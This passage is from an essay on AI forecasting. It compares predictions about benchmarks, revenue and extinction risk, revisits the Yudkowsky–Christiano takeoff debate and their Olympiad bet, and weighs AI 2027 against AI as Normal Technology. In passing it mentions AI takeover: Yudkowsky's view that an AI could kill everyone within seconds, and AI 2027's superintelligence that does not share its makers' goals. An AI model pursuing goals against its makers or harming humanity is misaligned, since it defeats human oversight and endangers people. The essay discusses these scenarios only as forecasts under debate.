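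| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were mostly accurate on benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

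Epoch AI also explains why someone who expects AGI late might still predict high benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, a co-author of the criticism of unfalsifiable doom stories, expects AGI to take decades, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects it much sooner. They disagree mainly about how strongly a high benchmark score indicates that AI can replace human workers, so another high score is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

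Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well come by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He also found that company leaders expected progress a little too early, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

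Todd says he was among those who underestimated the pace of AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the expert panel expected less, but models reached 94% by September. AI Digest's forecasters had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The two surveys may have scored the test differently, but people who expected AGI soon seem to have made a clearly better near-term forecast in this case.

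On the whole, *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

Other outcomes in Todd's comparison don't much favor either side. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, and Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced its solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd chose which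 forecasts to compare, and someone who expects AI to spread slowly might have chosen more questions about how ordinary firms use it.

### Does being right about progress make someone right about danger?

An onlooker who trusted the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters equally would average their estimates of 3% and 0.38% and put the chance of extinction by AI at 1.7%. If she then accepted the cautious likelihood ratio of 3.7 from the benchmark results, she would give the experts 79% of the weight, and her estimate would rise to 2.4%. But this calculation assumes that the group that was better at forecasting test scores is also better at forecasting extinction, which is what the two sides dispute.

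People who think the record matters can argue that the risk from powerful AI depends on when it arrives. A sceptic might be sure that it will come by 2100, and put the risk of extinction at 2% if it comes before 2035 and 0.2% if it comes later, when governments and safety researchers will have had more time. If she gives the early date a 10% chance, her estimate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%. If recent progress persuades her that the early date is 50% likely, her estimate rises to 1.1%. Anyone who reasons like this should have become more worried since 2022.

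They can also point to how the superforecasters reached their estimates. If the superforecasters' usual assumption that the world changes slowly led them to underestimate AI's progress by 2025, perhaps they should rely on it less when they conclude that AI won't kill everyone.

The other side can reply that the same assumption worked well on hydrogen, carbon removal and many rare events that didn't happen. Predicting how fast a technology will improve also differs from predicting how much harm it will do. An American in 1920 who correctly predicted how many cars there would be in 1970 could still have greatly overestimated the number of road deaths, because deaths per mile fell steeply. Whether AI wipes out humanity depends on what goals AI systems have, whether people notice problems in time and what governments do about them. A forecaster can extrapolate a benchmark without having a view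 on any of this. A sceptic who thinks the risk is 0.38% whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2080 has little reason to change that estimate.

Researchers have little evidence on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls it an open problem to extend the methods that work on short-term questions to distant ones. The blogger Scott Alexander raises a similar problem about AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). He writes that AI now matches or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to learn how its accuracy declines on unusual ones.

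The sceptics have the better argument about what benchmarks alone can show. But anyone whose estimate of the risk depends on how soon powerful AI arrives should revise it. Forecasters could make this easier to check by giving separate estimates for early and late arrival. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a similar pilot survey, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast AI's effects on society conditional on several hypothetical test results.

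Near-term questions about danger would be a fairer test than mathematics scores, and the AI Digest survey had a few. Its median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, but OpenAI did raise it. So even a group mostly worried about AI underestimated this danger. A sceptic can fairly answer that the rating describes what a model could help someone do, not how often people do it.

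The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Even a yes would depend partly on what Bostrom means by "AGI".

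## Did the dispute over takeoff speed yield different predictions?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to go from modest effects to overwhelming power with little warning. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects change that is extremely fast but continuous. In 2021 and 2022 they searched for events to which they gave different probabilities over the next few years, and found only one they could score.

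The argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought a single project could build a self-improving AI that quickly overtakes everyone else, while Hanson expected many groups to make gradual progress. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in the debate, though Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

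Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already transforming the world. He also expects companies to invest so heavily that nobody can leap far ahead with one cheap idea. In 2018 he proposed a test that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

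In *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky says he expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He compares AI to a nuclear reactor. The reaction fades if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 generations if each is 1.001 times as large. AI that helps improve AI might similarly achieve little until it crosses a threshold. He also doubts that weaker AI will affect output much, because regulators would still take years to approve a vaccine that an AI designed in an hour.

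Yudkowsky's favorite example of a jump is the human species. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every AI as useful as they can.

They also disagreed about the Wright brothers, whose plane flew when earlier machines hadn't. In a later conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, the researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out that the first flight barely affected the travel industry. Christiano expects the cost of travelling a mile to fall smoothly because many people are trying to lower it, but he thinks the height a machine can fly may jump because hardly anyone is working on it.

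### What "slow" means

Part of this dispute is verbal. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* reports that its author long assumed a slow takeoff took more years. Christiano uses the phrase to mean a smooth takeoff, which could bring large changes sooner.

If AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040, a fast takeoff could mean that 2038 looks much like today, while a slow one could mean that AI has been transforming the economy since 2034. The "slow" takeoff therefore brings major changes years earlier. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superhuman AI to come later. He measured from 2021, while Christiano measured back from the arrival of superhuman AI, and each was right about his own comparison.

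People also measure takeoff differently. Open Philanthropy measures takeoff speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. If that takes five years, but regulators and cautious customers keep most of the AI out of use until the end, takeoff could be gradual by this measure and fast by Christiano's. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that even without such delays, smooth progress in AI might hardly affect total output until AI is a large part of the economy.

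Christiano and Yudkowsky would still disagree if they stopped using "slow" and "fast". Christiano thinks the world will probably spend several years with AI that has transformed the economy but can't yet overpower humanity, and Yudkowsky thinks it probably won't.

### Why most of the bets fell through

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the conversations in which the two men looked for something to bet on. These are some of the ideas they considered.

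| Possible bet | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| World output grows by 10% in a year before any catastrophe | Christiano thought this very likely, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended |
| Ordinary programmers earn $10 million a year, or someone spends $10 trillion on training one model | Yudkowsky thought these fitted Christiano's view, but Christiano didn't expect either before the dangerous period |
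| Income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, doubles every year | Yudkowsky might have bet on any other outcome, but Christiano only wanted to bet against big jumps |
| Many AI benchmarks rise faster than their past trends | Yudkowsky also expected most measured trends to continue, and worried about how to define a break |

The second row is a misunderstanding that Yudkowsky and Christiano could clear up by talking. The other rows show a deeper difficulty, which Yudkowsky himself described. Each thought his own view fit the present world well. If Yudkowsky pointed to a trend that seemed to support him, Christiano would look at the same data and forecast that the trend would continue. Each was disappointed that the other had no strange prediction about the next few years.

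Yudkowsky also made a claim about where AI would end up, but didn't claim to know how it would get there. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or improved dramatically within two. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little can't then say that events surprised his opponents.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which high school students try to solve six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold medal standard in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the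 hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true.

Information theorists measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. When an AI won gold, that was log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or exactly one bit, of evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, that would have been log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, of evidence for Christiano's view, because both men had expected that outcome. It would have taken nearly eight such results to offset one gold.

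This also means the bet was unlikely to provide much evidence. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If one of them had given an event a 75% chance and the other 25%, each would have expected to gain about 0.8 bits, some 16 times as much. Yudkowsky doubted they could find such an event within five years.

Christiano's 4% event, an AI solving the "hardest" problem, did not happen in 2024 or 2025 under the rule he had written beforehand for picking that problem. The rule picked the third problem if it was about combinatorics and the sixth was about algebra, as in 2024. Google's AlphaProof failed on the third problem that year, though it solved the sixth, which almost no human contestant managed. In 2025 the rule picked the sixth problem, which the new models missed.

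Yudkowsky's 16% was also higher than the 8.6% that AI experts gave on a similar question in the 2022 tournament. But one commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%.

### Was it a test of takeoff?

As with the tournament's benchmark questions, a better forecast of an exam result doesn't by itself make someone right about takeoff.

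Christiano said beforehand that if AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would do so because a win would suggest that progress depends more on how much effort people put in and where, and less on the steady growth of models. If AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would still raise both probabilities, but by less.

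Raising Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% means multiplying his odds by 2.33. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, he must have thought it had about a 13% chance in a world heading for a hard takeoff and about a 6% chance otherwise. By the averaging rule, a failure to win gold should have lowered his 30% only to about 28%. The question's value of information was therefore modest, about 1.3% of the maximum, but he did state how much a gold would change his view on takeoff.

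He also explained why the result wouldn't test the central claims of his theory. Theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, so a gold medal couldn't test his habit of extrapolating trends. Few people had invested in the field, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his claim that progress is smooth where many people compete. The probability he bet on came largely from looking at old exam papers. He had started below 4%, then doubled his estimate after noticing how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four problems. If he had stayed at 4%, Yudkowsky would have earned two bits.

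Some readers doubted that the result should change anyone's mind much. One thought a win for Yudkowsky should shift an onlooker's odds by a factor of only about 1.05, because neither man had put much work into his forecast. Christiano largely agreed. When the result came in three years later, another reader admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

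Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a different objection, that the models solved nothing harder than AI had already solved. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, gave the five problems they solved difficulty ratings from 5 to 25, and the one they missed a 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and a Google model had solved one rated 30 from a similar American contest that spring. Epoch AI did credit the models with new reliability, since they could submit only one answer to each problem and made no logical errors in the five they solved.

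This is a good reason to think that little changed between May and July 2025, but it doesn't show that little had changed since Christiano and Yudkowsky made their bet, when both thought gold was unlikely. Yudkowsky won the bet, and AI reached gold sooner than Christiano expected. But the progress came in fairly small steps, from four problems solved in 2024 to five in 2025, which looks more like Christiano's theory.

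Epoch AI's forecasts also make the gold look a little more surprising. Before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve the third or sixth problem or find a really creative solution to any problem. Both companies' models then solved the third, which Epoch AI attributed to the problem being unusually straightforward. That excuse is better than most, because Epoch AI had warned beforehand that medals were a "fickle metric", and someone else had rated the problems' difficulty. But it had also written that solving either the third or the sixth problem would be at least a leap forward in writing proofs.

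### What else did they predict?

Other predictions in the 2021 conversations bear more directly on takeoff, though Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on odds for them. Christiano expected spending on AI to grow enormously before any catastrophe. He imagined hundreds of billions of dollars going into automating AI research at Google alone, a huge expansion of chip manufacturing, and eventually trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulation would stop AI from earning that much.

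Spending has since moved much closer to Christiano's picture. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Buying chips isn't the same as spending on research, and AI companies don't yet earn trillions. This is still probably the best evidence for Christiano in the exchange, but its strength is hard to judge because neither man gave a date or a probability.

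The same figures count against another of his predictions. He thought that Nvidia couldn't keep charging far more for its chips than they cost to make, and that it would fall behind other companies exposed to AI. In that quarter it kept more than half of its revenue as profit. But Yudkowsky gets no credit for this, because he had declined to make a counterprediction, and a chipmaker's profit margin has little to do with whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly.

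Christiano also guessed that income from Codex would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. That implies at most about $160 million a year by the end of 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion. If coding tools brought in even a twentieth of that revenue, they were earning about ten times the $160 million maximum. Growth that fast isn't necessarily a jump, though, and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted a growth curve of his own.

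Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the range of human performance on many tasks, and thought Yudkowsky's view implied it would move quickly. In mathematics, AI went from Olympiad gold to solving two Millennium problems in 16 months, one of them with a mathematician guiding the search. That seems quick, but neither man had said how many years would count as slow.

Without numbers, people can easily find evidence for either view after the fact. On 19 October 2021, in another of the MIRI conversations, Yudkowsky called one result an "iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he said that the reported results of EfficientZero, a game-playing system, falsified Christiano's view of current AI if they were true. Neither man had named these results as tests beforehand.

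AI also writes most of the code at leading companies now and does a growing share of their research. Christiano said that AI would automate AI research gradually, before any catastrophe. When he mentioned AI doing all of the research, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world, but didn't rule out partial automation. Christiano cares about the speed of the whole field, which he expects AI to double at some point, then double again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. We can't tell whether this doubling has begun by counting the lines of code AI writes.

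Economic growth hasn't noticeably accelerated, which is what both men would have expected by now. We may not be able to tell from growth who was right until very late. Suppose world output grows by 3%, 3%, 20% and 58% in four successive years, which roughly doubles it (1.03 × 1.03 × 1.20 × 1.58 ≈ 2). If output doubles again in the fifth year, takeoff was slow by Christiano's test, even though growth in the first two years was ordinary.

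Christiano and Yudkowsky still predict different things. Christiano expects unprecedented economic growth before AI becomes able to overpower humanity. He also expects an AI that can drastically improve itself in a month to be built years before one that can do so in a day. Yudkowsky thinks that a project outside the main race could find the crucial method first, and that its AI could go from harmless to lethal before its makers had permission to sell a self-driving car. He did say that 10% economic growth in a year, clearly caused by AI, would sound much more like Christiano's story.

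### How could they have made a better bet?

The Olympiad bet's main weakness was its link to the theories behind it. Christiano and Yudkowsky could each have written down how likely AI was to win gold if takeoff would be smooth, how likely it was if takeoff would be abrupt, and why the two differed. Christiano came close when he said how the result would change his view. Yudkowsky never said how it would change his, so nobody knows whether he would have become less confident of an abrupt takeoff if AI had failed to win gold.

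Yudkowsky and Christiano also needed clearer rules. On Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that the deadline was ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. If a company had first reached the gold standard in November 2025, the two would have had to argue about who had won.

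The yes-or-no question also left out information about timing. A commenter on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* thought that a gold medal in 2023 would have pointed to transformative AI well before 2030, but under the terms of the 2022 bet, gold in 2023 counted the same as gold in 2025.

Christiano wished he and Yudkowsky had found more bets, and a larger set could have made up for their fairly close odds. Suppose they had chosen ten tests on which many companies compete, and predicted for each whether a new model would make more than three years' worth of normal progress at once. Christiano might give each jump a 5% chance and Yudkowsky 20%. If the results were independent and no jumps occurred, the odds would shift towards Christiano by (0.95 / 0.80)¹⁰, or about 5.6 to 1. One jump would leave the odds almost where they started, and two would favor Yudkowsky by about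 4 to 1. Christiano's theory is about progress in areas where many people are trying hard, so these questions would also have tested it.

### Betting on the end of the world

A pessimist who bets directly on catastrophe can't collect after winning, the same problem Christiano pointed out in the discussion of growth. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

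This makes the bet a kind of loan, at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who could borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation would do better to borrow there, however worried they were, because neither loan would be repaid if the world ended. Caplan gets a better return than most savings accounts offer, provided that Yudkowsky is alive and able to pay. So we can infer very little from the terms about how probable either man thinks the end of the world is.

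They also didn't attach probabilities to the bet, so the outcome will be hard to interpret. If Yudkowsky had given a 50% chance to the world ending by 2030 and Caplan 1%, the world's survival would favor Caplan by 99 to 50, which is about one bit of evidence, the same as Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad.

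## Do "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" expect different things this decade?

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" came out two weeks apart in April 2025 and described opposite futures for AI. That summer, members of both groups spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and couldn't find one.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a detailed scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2026 the company's AI systems take over more and more of its programming. During 2027 they automate all of it and then become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. The superintelligent AI doesn't share its makers' goals.

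*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about their essay, describes four stages they think each advance goes through.

1. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training models.
2. Companies build products that use it.
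3. People and firms start to use the products.
4. Firms, professions and governments change their routines and rules to suit them.

Each stage needs lessons from the later ones, so inventors can't get far ahead of users. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars, however, have taken more than two decades because developers had to try each version on real roads. An AI tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

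### Would automating AI research remove the other bottlenecks?

*AI 2027* predicts that AI capable of AI research will build better AI, which will then do the research even faster. One objection is that even brilliant artificial researchers would have to wait for computer chips to run their experiments. *AI 2027* replies that about half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better use of chips. If AI made that half go ten times as fast while the number of chips stayed the same, overall progress would still be five times as fast.

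In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. A smarter model still can't learn a company's trade secrets or unwritten habits from public data, or find out whether a drug is safe without a trial. Even obvious improvements can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite its well-known drawbacks.

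If a company automated its research, the two sides could therefore expect very different things to follow. Until one does, they may have little to disagree about.

### The search for a near-term test

The workshop took place in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Afterwards Carlini drafted a joint essay, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland helped revise until everyone was satisfied. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

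The two sides first had to agree on what "strong AGI" meant. They settled on AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Most other definitions of AGI set a lower standard.

Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI deployed within ten years would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. The two sides also shared several forecasts.

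| Forecast from November 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI may beat the best people on all the main benchmarks of 2025, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3 | AI has nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, under some conditions |
| Before strong AGI, automation will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | One leading company's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
| In early 2029, AI still won't be able to discover new science independently | Overtaken in mathematics |
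| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | On course so far |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unreliable at errands such as booking a flight to Paris | Too early to tell |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Too early to tell, but some of the forecasters have changed their minds |

The forecast about benchmarks has held up well so far, but the essay only called the result "possible", and such a forecast can hardly fail. GPT-6 Astra also relied on extra software for its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

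The forecast about science has done much worse. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

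On an ordinary reading, AI did in 11 months what both sides thought it wouldn't be able to do for more than three years. Someone could still defend the forecast by arguing that the model didn't work "independently", because people chose the problems, or that mathematics isn't "science", because it involves no experiments. But nobody had written down these exceptions in 2025.

The forecast about research speed is harder to judge. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks,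 and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The joint essay gave no number for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy defines progress as dramatically accelerated when AI makes it twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. If she is right, both sides underestimated how much AI would speed up research before strong AGI.

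The economy looks much as both sides expected. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he agrees with them that AI is affecting work slowly, because economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

### Why their agreement was weak evidence

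When these opponents agree on a forecast, their agreement shows that it doesn't depend on the premises they dispute, but the premises they share could still be wrong. They had studied the same models and trends, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. They also revised the text until nobody objected, which favors vague statements.

Both sides accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but they also differed in how confident they were. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. These three only barely accepted the claim, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect strong AGI any time soon.

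Suppose Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance that strong AGI would arrive before 2029, and Narayanan gave 2%. Both could sign the sentence. But if strong AGI arrived by then, the likelihood ratio would be 20 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favor. If it didn't, the ratio would be 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1, in Narayanan's favor. These percentages are invented, but the real ones must have differed a lot because the medians were so far apart. The workshop focused on strongly held disagreements, so its participants could easily have missed one between "fairly unlikely" and "almost impossible".

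Without such numbers, we can't say how much the surprises of 2026 favor either side. METR's finding surprised Kokotajlo too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in their forecasting model with Kokotajlo's settings. Narayanan and Kapoor never published a figure, but if they would have given 1%, the finding favors Kokotajlo by up to 4 to 1.

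### How the dates have moved

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. So the scenario was already faster than any of the three expected, and by November 2025 all three had moved their dates two to four years later.

The AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, again moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

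That August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a simple way to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo guessed that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The starting point is very uncertain, since an earlier METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, while Anthropic's staff put it at about four.

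The same update estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Some predictions had been wrong. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not done so, and a survey showed no increase in public concern about AI.

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and that level of ability is close to strong AGI. At least some of them have therefore abandoned the forecast they shared with Narayanan and Kapoor a year earlier.

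Part of this change may come from a difference in the question being answered, since the new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The team admitted in August that it hadn't been clear about this before. Others who expect rapid progress are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

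### Same evidence, different dates

In 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing at different levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan, apparently discussing the same chart, wrote that the chart doesn't imply we are anywhere close to superintelligence.

He argues that handing tasks to an AI doesn't mean automating the whole process, and that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and it isn't clear that users are getting better software. He predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs won't cause a sudden jump, because people will still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive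 while science as a whole has slowed by most measures.

METR found that automation does seem to have made progress faster at Anthropic, which is evidence against Narayanan on one of these steps. He can reply that METR measured mostly tasks with clear answers. The finding also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI researchers were nowhere close to self-improving AI. But it doesn't settle whether the acceleration will be self-reinforcing. Cotra writes that if it is, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck.

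People outside the two camps also read evidence differently. According to Epoch AI, Ege Erdil trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, his colleague at Mechanize, both see AI excel at hard exams and fail at things most people find easy, but Barnett expects AGI sooner.

For example, suppose a remote office job takes 100 skills, and AI has gone from having 40 of them to 70 in two years. One person projects the same rate of 15 skills a year and expects AI to learn the rest in two years. Another thinks AI learned the easy skills first and has barely improved at the remaining 30, such as noticing that a client is unhappy, so she expects those to take decades. They agree about which skills AI has today, so another exam result won't settle their disagreement. They could instead pick ten of the missing skills and forecast how many AI will have in two years.

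### What is left to disagree about

Some of the remaining dispute is verbal. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, while Kokotajlo's team usually talks about the system alone. Suppose a company finishes training a model that could do any remote job after a month of practice. Kokotajlo's team might say that strong AGI already exists, while Narayanan and Kapoor might say that it will exist in a month. If both sides expect the same things to happen during that month, they disagree only about the word. But they would still disagree if they stopped using the term, because Narayanan and Kapoor also think that no company could build such a model in a laboratory without a long period of feedback from real use.

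The argument over "normal" is mostly about framing. Both sides expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description of today's AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. They use "normal" to recommend treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. No forecast can by itself prove that recommendation right or wrong.

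"AI as Normal Technology" and people who expect fast change also disagree about how quickly AI is spreading now. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Adoption looks rapid when measured by the number of people with access, but not when measured by hours of serious use. Both sides could drop the word "adoption" and forecast hours of serious use instead.

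Other disagreements are predictive but will take longer to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. This prediction can't be confirmed before 2075, but it could turn out wrong much sooner. The two sides also disagree about when AI will stop failing at simple errands. Kokotajlo's team thinks developers will probably fix this within ten years and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. The disagreement about errands is a better test because it could produce evidence by 2030.

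Narayanan and Kapoor have made one prediction that could be tested even sooner. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple software. AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2026 but did not outperform them. Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and they count AI among the tools. If the human team may use the AI it is competing with, the prediction can hardly fail. The two sides should agree on which software the team may use, then score the team and the AI on a few hundred political questions.

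### Is there a middle ground?

Many readers have looked for a middle position between the two texts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly difficult, because each text rests on its own account of how technology changes society, and combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. They think that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole. They also consider it already moderate, since it predicts larger effects on work than many economists do.

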